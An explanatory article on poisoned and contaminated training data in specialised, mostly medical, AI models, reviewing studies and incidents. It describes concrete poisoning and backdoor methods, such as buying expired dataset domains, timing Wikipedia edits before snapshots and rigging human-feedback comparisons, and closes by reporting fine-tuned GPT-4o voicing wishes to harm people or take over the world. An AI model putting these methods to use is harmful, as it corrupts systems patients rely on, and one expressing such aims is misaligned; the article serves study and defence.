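# Poisoned and contaminated training data in specialised AI models

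## What contaminated training data is

Training data is contaminated when it contains wrong, misleading or unsuitable records, whatever the cause. Contamination can affect any AI model, but it is a particular concern for specialised models, which serve one field such as medicine, law, finance or software. Developers usually make a specialised model by training a general one further on records from the field. Those collections are much smaller than the general model's training data, and outsiders can seldom inspect them.

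In an invented example, a clinic uses an assistant that a vendor trained on 20,000 past consultation records. The assistant answers well on blood pressure, antibiotics and vaccination, but its answers give a daily schedule for methotrexate in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The correct schedule is once a week, and daily dosing can kill. The error came from the training records. Sixty of them mention methotrexate, and in forty of those a faulty export from an older system had changed "weekly" to "daily". The forty bad records are 0.2% of the total, but two thirds of those that mention the drug.

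In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues deliberately produced a fault of this kind. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o further on real patient notes, one with sound answers and the other with harmful answers. The version trained on sound answers recommended a dangerous drug combination in 0.5% of test cases, and the version trained on harmful answers did so in 60.2%. On MedQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) in the style of a medical exam, the sound version scored 80.8% and the harmful version 80.2%. Yang and colleagues describe the two versions as having the same level of general medical ability. This slightly overstates the similarity, because on PubMedQA, another medical benchmark, the sound version scored 67.7% and the harmful version 61.2%, a difference of roughly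 three standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Still, few buyers would suspect from a six-point drop on one exam that a model recommends dangerous drug combinations.

### How a specialised model is made

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns input text into output text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of mostly public text. The result is called a base model.

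Suppose the training text reads "methotrexate 15 mg once" and the model gives the word "weekly" a probability of 0.90 and "daily" 0.05. The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. If the record has "weekly", the loss is about 0.1. If it has "daily", the loss is about 3. The program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

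new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. The calculation doesn't account for whether the record is true. A wrong record can push harder than a right one, because the size of the push depends on how badly the model predicted the word. In this example, the push on the model's score for the recorded word is proportional to 0.95 for "daily" and 0.10 for "weekly". One step changes little, but the effects of forty such records add up over several passes. Because the model uses the same weights for many phrasings, the error can spread to questions that look nothing like the original notes.

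Some developers continue pretraining on text from the field, such as textbooks, case reports or contracts. The model is still trained to predict the next word. Most developers then move to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as a patient note followed by the advice a good clinician would give. The clinic's forty records caused the damage at this stage.

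Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices instead. In use, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are the thin matrices it trains. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, at a typical thickness of 8, hold 65,536 in total. Bad training records therefore don't change W, and a developer can recover the base model by discarding B and A. While B and A are in place, though, they can give the model harmful behaviour as well as useful behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts LoRA as fine-tuning for security purposes.

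A last stage of training uses human feedback. In the standard arrangement, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its classification of attacks on machine learning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The faulty data at this stage are people's judgements. If busy clinicians keep approving fluent answers that they have not checked, the model learns to give fluent answers whether or not they are correct. NIST also lists this stage as a possible target of attack, since developers may gather the judgements from many people.

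### Sorting bad data by cause and by effect

Bad records can come from honest mistakes. In 2025 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* recorded that Med-Gemini, Google's medical AI, had produced the term "basilar ganglia" in published launch material. No such structure exists. The term confuses the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, with a different structure. According to a news report in the database, Google first called the error a typo, then later wrote that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. The news report does not test this explanation, but a model could plausibly learn a clerical error this way.

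AI-written material is a separate cause of contamination because its defects are systematic. A language model that drafts medical notes tends to describe typical cases. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that when later models train on such notes without human checking, rare but critical findings such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) disappear from the notes they write. Each note may look fine, and the loss is visible only across the whole collection.

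Data poisoning is contamination that someone causes deliberately to change what a model does, either by inserting records or by altering existing ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a corrupted model. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model may end up with a compromised assistant even if its own records are sound. A record counts as poisoned because of the intent behind it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Yang and colleagues, for example, had a language model write their harmful answers.

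Some contamination lowers a model's accuracy across all its inputs. NIST gives an early example from 2008, when researchers attacked a spam filter by adding long runs of words from legitimate mail to the spam messages in its training set. The filter began to block legitimate mail, so its users had reason to stop relying on it. This kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

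Other contamination makes a model give wrong answers on one topic without affecting its answers on others, as in the methotrexate case. The more the training data contains about the topic, the more bad records this takes. NIST describes attacks on a "subpopulation", meaning all the inputs that share some feature, and the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of that group. An obscure drug is therefore an easier target than aspirin.

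A backdoor is narrower still. It is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. In the first well-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Fendley and colleagues describe text triggers that consist of a sentence structure or writing style, which a human reader would not notice.

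Accidents and sabotage can have the same effect on a model. A faulty export, an AI scribe's error or a saboteur could each put "daily" in the same forty records, and the resulting model would be the same. Even a backdoor can arise by accident. If one department's notes all carry the same template heading, and that department recorded its doses in the wrong unit, a model may learn to give wrong doses whenever the heading appears. In work cited by NIST, Khaddaj and colleagues show formally that, without some further assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An investigator who finds the behaviour still has to check the records and their provenance (where each came from and who has changed it since) to learn whether anyone intended it.

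### Measuring the damage

Two measures recur throughout the research. Clean accuracy is how well a poisoned model performs on inputs that the attack does not target:

clean accuracy = correct answers on untargeted inputs ÷ all untargeted inputs tested

Attack success rate is the share of relevant inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = relevant inputs with the attacker's result ÷ all relevant inputs tested

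The following results are invented. Four versions of the clinic's assistant answer 1,000 questions on subjects other than methotrexate, then 100 questions about methotrexate, then the same 100 with a trigger phrase added.

| Version of the assistant | Other questions correct, of 1,000 | "Daily" answers, no trigger, of 100 | "Daily" answers, with trigger, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound records | 900 | 1 | 1 |
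| Random errors throughout | 720 | 6 | 6 |
| Poisoned on methotrexate | 898 | 84 | 84 |
| Backdoor | 899 | 1 | 92 |

The version with a poisoned topic has a clean accuracy of 89.8% and an attack success rate of 84%. The backdoored version has a clean accuracy of 89.9% and an attack success rate of 92%, but a tester can measure the latter only by knowing the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored version gives the same single "daily" answer as the sound one. Random errors, by contrast, lower ordinary accuracy by 18 points, which is easy to notice.

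Adding the methotrexate questions to the main test would not help much. If 5 of 1,000 questions concerned the drug and the model got all of them wrong, its total score would fall by at most half a percentage point. The standard error of a score near 90% on 1,000 questions is about one point, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

An attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned data meant to provoke unnecessary tests, and it recommended X-rays in 98% of cases. The version fine-tuned on sound answers recommended them in 71.5%, a difference of 26.5 percentage points. The rate of dangerous drug combinations rose far more, from 0.5% to 60.2%, though its final level was lower.

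Studies also define attack success differently, so the same percentage in two papers can mean different things. Fendley and colleagues average success over all the attacked test inputs. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, only that answer counts as a success, but if the attacker just wants errors, any wrong answer does. Yang and colleagues instead count the cases in which the attack reversed a positive prediction by the original model.

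Researchers also report the poison rate, which is the share of training records that are poisoned. This rate can mislead developers because the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo in which the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. The poison rate was about a hundred times lower in the larger set.

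### Problems that look similar

Many specialised products supplement a model's weights with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. An outdated dosing sheet in that store can produce the same wrong advice as the clinic's forty records. Deleting the sheet stops later answers from drawing on it, whereas a contaminated model keeps its fault until someone retrains or otherwise alters it.

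Sources classify poisoned retrieval data differently. NIST treats a poisoned document store as a form of indirect prompt injection. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, define data poisoning to include malicious data at the "embedding" stage, when text is turned into lists of numbers that retrieval systems use for searching. Li and colleagues exclude retrieved content from fine-tuning attacks because it does not change the model's weights. Their distinction is more useful for anyone trying to repair a system, because it separates faults that can be fixed by deleting a document from those that cannot.

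Prompt injection also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read while in use, such as a web page or an imported clinical note. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* also distinguishes attacks that alter a model's internal representations during training from those that use crafted prompts at run time. For tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates the run-time danger as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

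A malicious prompt and poisoned training data can produce nearly identical behaviour. When Yang and colleagues gave an unaltered GPT-4o a malicious prompt, it recommended dangerous drug combinations in 61.2% of cases, within about a percentage point of the rate after poisoned fine-tuning. A pharmacist who saw only the advice could not tell which had caused it. An engineer could begin by running the same cases with a clean prompt and no retrieved documents. If the bad advice persists, the weights are suspect.

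"Contamination" also commonly means the leak of benchmark questions into training data. The leaked questions may be accurate, and training on them may not harm the model, but its score on that benchmark no longer measures how well it answers questions it has not seen.

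## How bad data reaches a specialised model

A company that sells a specialised model builds it largely from other people's work. Another developer trained the base model, mostly on public text. Doctors, clerks and software wrote the customer records, and contractors may have labelled them. Once the product is on sale, its users' ratings may also be used for training. Bad data can enter at any of these points, by accident or on purpose.

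### The inherited base model

A developer who fine-tunes a base model also inherits its faults. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested whether a backdoor would survive a change of task. They trained an image classifier on US traffic signs and gave it a backdoor triggered by a small sticker on the sign. Then they retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might after downloading it. The retrained classifier identified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a classifier retrained from a version without the backdoor. When the signs carried the sticker, it identified 61.6% correctly, compared with 70.2% for the classifier without the backdoor.

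The paper's headline figure is a 25% drop in accuracy on signs with the sticker, but Gu and colleagues reached it only by strengthening the neurons that responded to the sticker. This also cut accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might notice. In their scenario, the user retrained only the last few layers and left the earlier ones, where the network detected the sticker, unchanged. LoRA also leaves the original weights in place, though the matrices it adds may or may not cancel an inherited backdoor.

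### Public and bought datasets

Base models learn from collections of data too large for anyone to read. Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter such a collection, and measured the effect. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could insert data into one, and found two ways to do it.

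For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image collections publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names on the list later expire, and anyone can then buy them and choose which pictures the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

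To see whether anyone still downloaded these old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only error messages. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

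Attackers can also insert false text through Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from official snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month on a predictable schedule. A false edit made shortly before Wikipedia copies an article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor reverts it an hour later. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers did not test these estimates by editing articles, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below them.

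A later version of the paper reports that, after the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file that change if the file changes. The most popular download tool can check them. However, requiring a match can exclude more than half of the images still online. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, apparently mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also can't help if a page was already false when the maintainer first collected it.

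Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had used the expired-domain attack. They found a single suspicious domain in one dataset, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. As of 2023, the attack was cheap and practical, but there was no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

Buying a smaller dataset on one subject doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Carlini and colleagues found that some smaller collections consist almost entirely of images from one of the giant lists, so they contain the same expired addresses. A buyer is safer if the seller provides stored copies and can document where they came from.

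### Customer records, labels and feedback

The records used to specialise a model usually come from systems built for other purposes, such as billing or patient care. Errors can enter through a faulty export from a clinic's system or through notes drafted by AI. Records may also come from the product's own users, which lets strangers add bad data.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied this last route. They fine-tuned language models on ten datasets that taught them to judge whether a text was positive or toxic, and put between 20 and 400 bad examples into five of the ten. The bad examples linked a film character's name with positive judgements. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using negative passages that mentioned the name. The two larger models classified nearly all of these passages as positive, and their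 accuracy on ordinary text didn't change. If a vendor pools data from many customers, bad records from one of them could affect the others in the same way. Wan and colleagues also showed that the attack is possible even when every bad example is correctly labelled, so a reviewer who only checks labels would find nothing wrong.

Bad data can also come from contractors who compare answers for a model's last stage of training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest contractor using a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons. The contractor adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The comparisons train a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences. With 212 altered comparisons (0.5%), the reward model rated the safe answer higher in 44% of cases when the word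 was present, down from 75%.

The chat model that people use was much harder to corrupt. An attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to survive into the finished model. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the final stage of training, in which the chat model writes new answers and the reward model, not the contractor, scores them. Smaller amounts were enough when training ran for longer or when the attack covered just one harmful topic. In the original data collection, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers to it. Giving those jobs to different people would make the attack harder.

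Ratings from ordinary users carry a similar risk, with less control over who gives them. A hospital might collect only 2,000 ratings, 5% of which is 100, and it is unknown whether 100 bad ratings would be enough. Rando and Tramèr varied the share of bad comparisons in a collection of fixed size, so their results can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

### Partners and insiders

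Hospitals that can't pool their records sometimes train a model together by federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who combines them into one model without seeing the records. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fifty hospitals with 20,000 records each, where one hospital has 250 bad records. These make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but 0.025% of the total. A dishonest hospital could also tamper with the weight changes instead of its records, which is closer to what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning.

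Abtahi and colleagues worry most about attacks by employees. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, documentation clerks and research coordinators all add records as part of their jobs. In this analysis, they have no access to the model's code or the computers that train it, but they can still carry out an attack if they know roughly what kind of model their records will train.

### Whether private data is more exposed

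Abtahi and colleagues argue that building a model in house doesn't protect a hospital from bad data. Its employees can still add bad records, and the hospital probably starts from someone else's base model. It is also likely to have fewer security specialists than a large vendor. These are good reasons not to be complacent, but they don't show that private data is more exposed than public data.

Specialised models may be more vulnerable to bad data than general ones. Almost anyone can see that a picture of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", but few people would question a daily dose of methotrexate. Rare cases also have few records, so a handful of errors can outweigh the correct entries. A clinic's data might mention methotrexate only sixty times, for example. Public benchmarks seldom cover the exact task a product performs, and a hospital's private assistant may have none of the outside researchers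 who test a widely used general model.

Privacy law only partly explains why coordinated attacks on medical data go undetected. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, create blind spots, because finding such an attack means comparing many patients' records. But they acknowledge that both laws allow these comparisons for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. Most institutions avoid them because they fear breaking the rules. The obstacle is therefore mainly caution and paperwork, which a hospital can overcome if it considers the problem serious enough.

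Private data is much harder for outsiders to reach. Buying an expired domain doesn't affect a hospital's record system. Abtahi and colleagues imagine outsiders who pose as patients and tell doctors scripted medical histories. They estimate this would take 200 to 500 recruits, 12 to 18 months and between $20,000 and $200,000. That is far more money and effort than the $60 domain purchase, though the two attacks wouldn't achieve the same thing.

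A private dataset may also be small enough for someone to read in full. At two minutes each, 20,000 consultation records would take one person about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, which is expensive but possible. Looking at 400 million images for one second each would take more than twelve years without a break.

Reading a random sample works better on a small dataset, where a given number of poisoned records makes up a larger share. If 250 images in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned, a sample of 200 would contain about five of them. If the same 250 were in a collection of a million, the sample would probably contain none. The higher rate therefore seems likely to make detection easier, although Abtahi and colleagues, who give the example of 250 in 10,000, suggest that it helps an attacker evade statistical detection. The reader still has to recognise a bad record, and the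 correctly labelled examples in Wan and colleagues' experiment would be easy to miss.

On balance, the claim holds up better for mistakes than for sabotage. Honest errors come from inside the organisation, so keeping strangers out does not prevent them, and they are hard to find because expert readers and suitable tests are scarce. Far fewer people have the chance to attempt sabotage, though a successful attempt may stay hidden for longer. Which effect matters more depends on how many people can add or change records, which an organisation can count. None of the studies discussed here measures how often private and public datasets are poisoned.

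### The 2026 healthcare analysis

Abtahi and colleagues' paper is the most detailed attempt to apply this research to hospitals. They used 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical scenarios, but did not attack any real system.

| What goes wrong | How the bad data gets in | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray model misses pneumonia in one group of patients | Employee with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
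| A clinical language model favours certain drugs | Employee with access to feedback data | 6–12 months | Medium |
| An operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Employee who enters false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| A shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | Compromised partner institution | More than a year | Medium |
| Many clinical models learn from fake patients' notes | Recruits with scripted histories | More than a year, or never | Low |
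| An organ-matching model favours certain centres or groups | Employee at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| A triage model puts some groups last in a crisis | Employee with access to past crisis records | More than a year | Low |
| A commercial base model carries a fault to 50–200 institutions | Vendor employee, competitor or foreign state | More than a year | Medium |

None of the scenarios has a "high" confidence rating, which is reserved for direct support from studies relevant to health care. The detection times are expert judgement, though some of the reasoning behind them is persuasive. For example, the United States has only about 40,000 organ transplants a year, and the effects on survival take years to appear, so a small bias in an allocation model could go unnoticed for a long time.

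The paper's table of success rates for poisoning attacks is less reliable. It gives rates of 60% to 95%, with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, for different types of medical system. The studies it cites tested other things, but a reader could easily mistake these figures for results from hospitals.

| System in the table | Samples and success rate given | What the cited study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500; 60–80% | Wan and colleagues: sentiment and toxicity tasks; 20–400 examples; up to nearly 100% |
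| Language model for clinical decisions | 100–250; 60–75% | Rando and Tramèr: general chat; 212 labels misled the reward model, but the finished model took about 2,100 |
| Image model for radiology and pathology | 100–500; 70–95% | Gu and colleagues: handwritten digits and traffic signs; over 90% |
| Language model trained across institutions | 250; at least 60% | Wan and colleagues: no training across institutions |
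| Scheduling agent | 150–300; 65–80% | *SleeperNets*: six simulated environments; 100% |

The last study, *SleeperNets* (2024), by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, concerns software agents that learn by trial and error. Its test environments included a video game, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, and none involved a hospital schedule. The table's remaining row, on a newer type of image model called vision transformers, cites only work from 2018, about two years before researchers introduced them.

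The table's medical labels describe systems that the main cited studies never tested. Abtahi and colleagues do state that the figures come from laboratory experiments, and the table points to ten further references in a supplement, which may account for some of the ranges. The table doesn't consistently exaggerate, since several of the original results were higher than its figures.

Two claims in the text have weak support. One is that attacks through human feedback succeed with less than 1% of the data poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, this was true of the reward model but generally not of the finished model. The other is that an image model needs about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it learns from 10,000 images or a million. The paper cites a later version of Gu and colleagues' work for this. The 2017 version used 8,612 images of traffic signs and a standard set of handwritten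 digits. In the digit experiment, the smallest share of poisoned images that Gu and colleagues single out as successful is 10%, which would be several thousand images. Experiments on language models, covered in a later section, better support the idea that the number of bad records matters more than their share.

Yang and colleagues' experiment with real patient notes provides more direct evidence about medicine than anything in this table. It was also a laboratory study, in which the researchers controlled the whole training set.

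### Reported incidents

Few real cases are publicly documented. The security company Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often data poisoning happens. The lack of figures isn't very reassuring, because a poisoned model can look like one that makes ordinary mistakes, and a company that finds the cause may have little reason to publish it.

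Among medical products, the Med-Gemini error described earlier is well attested, but only Google's own account traces it to the training data.

Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a better-known case, quoting a technology journalist who published a web page falsely ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The event seems well documented, but the chatbots probably found the page through live web search rather than training, which would have left the models' weights unchanged. A day is very little time for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result.

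A blog post by Lakera, which sells AI security products, describes a case closer to real poisoning. According to the post, researchers documented in January 2025 that hidden instructions in code comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had affected a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on that code. If the account is accurate, public code carried a backdoor into a fine-tuned model. The evidence is weak, though, because it is a vendor's summary without the original researchers' measurements. It also doesn't establish that customers were using the affected model.

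Vectra AI mentions another case, from May 2026, in which researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Removing malware is different from repairing a model that has learned something false, but the case matters to anyone who downloads a base model because it shows that popular files have not necessarily been checked.

None of these is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a specialised product that was in use.

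### The Poison Fountain campaign

In January 2026 a group began openly encouraging people to poison training data. The technology news site The Register broke the story on 11 January, about a week after the project, called Poison Fountain, started. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reproduces the opening of that report, which describes "a handful of industry insiders" who were alarmed by what AI companies were building and wanted to undermine the technology. They asked website owners to add links that would lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to poisoned text. The news site Futurism adds that the group's members work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from The Register's source.

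At least one outside developer has helped to spread the idea. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an add-on for Discourse, a popular program for running online forums. It puts links to the poisoned text on a forum's pages and hides them from human visitors. By default, it also uses the site's robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to collect that text, so it can only affect companies whose crawlers ignore such requests.

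The sources cited here don't show that the campaign has affected any model. The add-on's description says that training on the text will harm a model, while Futurism says only that the campaign could "in theory" cause serious trouble at a large enough scale. A commenter in the online discussion *Poison Fountain* doubted that it would matter much, because many recent improvements in AI came from reinforcement learning and better methods at run time, neither of which depends on newly collected web pages. That is one person's opinion, and it doesn't rule out harm to new base models. The poisoned text could reach a specialised model only through its base model or through web pages that the vendor collected itself. To show that the campaign works, someone would need to find the text in a company's training data after filtering and then compare models trained with and without it.

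## What honest errors do to a model

Label noise means wrong answers or categories attached to training examples. It can be random, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box, or follow a pattern, as when a clinic regularly overlooks one disease. Patterned noise can do more harm than random noise, even with fewer mistakes.

### Random errors

Suppose a model sorts patients into two classes, those with a disease and those without, and puts a share e of them in the wrong class. This is its true error. The developer can only compare the model's answers with the records, in which every label has the same chance r of being wrong. The model disagrees with a record if it is wrong about a patient whose label is right, which happens in a share e(1 − r) of cases, or right about a patient whose label is wrong, which happens in a share (1 − e)r. If the model and the label are both wrong, they agree,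 because there are only two classes. So:

measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

If 20% of labels are wrong, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. Both look poor, but the better model still scores better. This holds whenever the fraction of wrong labels, r, is below one half, because measured error rises with true error at a rate of 1 − 2r, which is then positive. The classifier that best fits the noisy records is therefore also the best one for the real patients. If r is one half, every model has a measured error of 50% and the labels are useless, and if r is higher, the worse model scores better.

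If each label has the same chance r, below 50%, of being flipped, a patient whose true probability of disease is p is recorded as having it with probability r + (1 − 2r)p. This is above 50% exactly when p is, so a model that calls a case positive above 50% makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

This reassurance depends on having plenty of data. In the example, noise shrank the gap between the two models from five points to three. At a noise rate of r, telling them apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many records as it would with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. With few records, a large model may also memorise the wrong labels.

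Random noise also distorts the probabilities. At 20% noise, a patient with a 95% chance of disease appears to have a 77% chance, and a patient with almost no chance appears to have a 20% chance. If a product recommends a scan whenever the risk exceeds 10%, it will recommend one for everybody.

### Errors with a pattern

Now suppose that doctors record 40% of the patients who have the disease as healthy, but never record a healthy patient as ill. A patient who has the disease with probability p is then recorded as ill with probability 0.6p. A model that learns these records well calls a case positive only when 0.6p is above 0.5, so p must exceed 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

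Among 1,000 patients who each have a 70% chance of the disease, about 700 have it. If 40% of those cases are wrongly recorded as negative, the records show disease in only 420 patients. A model trained on these records learns a probability of 42%, classifies all 1,000 patients as negative and misses the 700 who are sick. If healthy patients were also mislabelled at a 40% rate, the records would show disease in 54% of the patients and the model would classify them all as positive, even though 400 labels would be wrong instead of 280.

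A diagnostic product trained on such records would catch the clear cases and miss many of the uncertain ones, where doctors most need help. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't bring the 83% any closer to 50%. A vendor who knew that doctors missed 40% of cases could correct for this by lowering the model's cut-off from 50% to 30%, but the vendor would have to get the 40% figure from another source, such as biopsies or later follow-up. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group of patients than in another, each group needs its own cut-off.

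The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk. The clinic's faulty export corrupted few of its records overall, but most of those on methotrexate. For a question about that drug, r is above one half, so the wrong answer fits the records best.

### How much wrong data GPT-4o tolerated

Language models write whole answers instead of choosing between two classes, so the formulas are only a rough guide to their behaviour. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured the effect of wrong answers directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law. Three experts had sorted the examples into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong ones. Each set was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct, and the rest was either all obviously wrong or all subtly wrong. Coding had no subtly wrong examples, which left 35 combinations,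 each run with three random seeds.

To test the models, the researchers generated 100 questions for each field and had another language model rate the answers on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. The table shows the share of rated answers that were poor or dangerous, the two lowest categories, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Wrong examples in training | Coding, obvious | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
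|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 67% | 77% | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 6% | 56% | 22% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The untuned GPT-4o gave poor or dangerous answers to 4% of the coding questions and to none of the other questions. Ouyang and colleagues report that the models mostly recovered when more than 50% of the data was correct. The table is consistent with that threshold, but the tested shares are too far apart to locate it precisely.

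Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about smaller amounts of wrong data. They write in the abstract and conclusion that 10% to 25% wrong data does dramatic harm, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant. Their tables support the results section. With 10% wrong data, the coding model did slightly better than the untuned one. Perhaps the abstract should have given 10% to 25% as the share of correct data, since models with that little correct data did badly.

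The fine-tuned models did give fewer excellent answers. The judge rated 92 of the untuned model's 100 health answers as excellent, but only 42 from the model trained on 10% obviously wrong data. In finance the number fell from 89 to 16, and in law from 78 to 9. Ouyang and colleagues treat this as part of the harm done by bad data. But the model trained on 25% wrong health data gave 44 excellent answers, slightly more than the one trained on 10%, so the share of errors doesn't seem to explain the drop. The fine-tuning itself may have caused it, for example by teaching the model a plainer style of answer. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct data would have shown whether it did, but the "100% correct" point in the paper's graphs is the untuned GPT-4o.

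Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones in most of these tests. When 75% of its training data was wrong, the finance model gave bad answers 58% of the time if the errors were obvious and 6% of the time if they were subtle. A subtly wrong answer may still contain much that is right, so training on it may do less harm. The judge may also have missed some subtle mistakes in the models' answers, which would make the models trained on subtle errors look better than they were. Human reviewers could also miss subtle errors in the training data, so these may still be the greater practical problem.

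The low figures in the table don't show that a quarter of the data can safely be wrong. A model that gives no bad answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of bad answers as high as about 3%, and the finance and health results for subtle errors rest on only about 50 answers each. The researchers also ran the tests at "temperature 0", which makes the model always pick the most probable next word. A model that had learned to give bad advice a quarter of the time might never give it at this setting, but could in a product that chooses words with some randomness. The questions ranged across each field, so the tests could easily miss a cluster of errors about one drug.

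### When bad examples change behaviour elsewhere

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models questions unrelated to the training field, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil. With 90% subtly wrong data, the judge rated 39% of the finance model's answers and 47% of the law model's as harmful. After training on obvious errors, the rates were 23% and 30%. None of the coding models gave a harmful answer to these questions, and neither did any finance or law model whose training data was at least half correct. The paper's figures for health are identical to those for finance, apparently because of a copying error, so the health results are unknown.

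This spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The training examples didn't warn the user about the flaws. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way.

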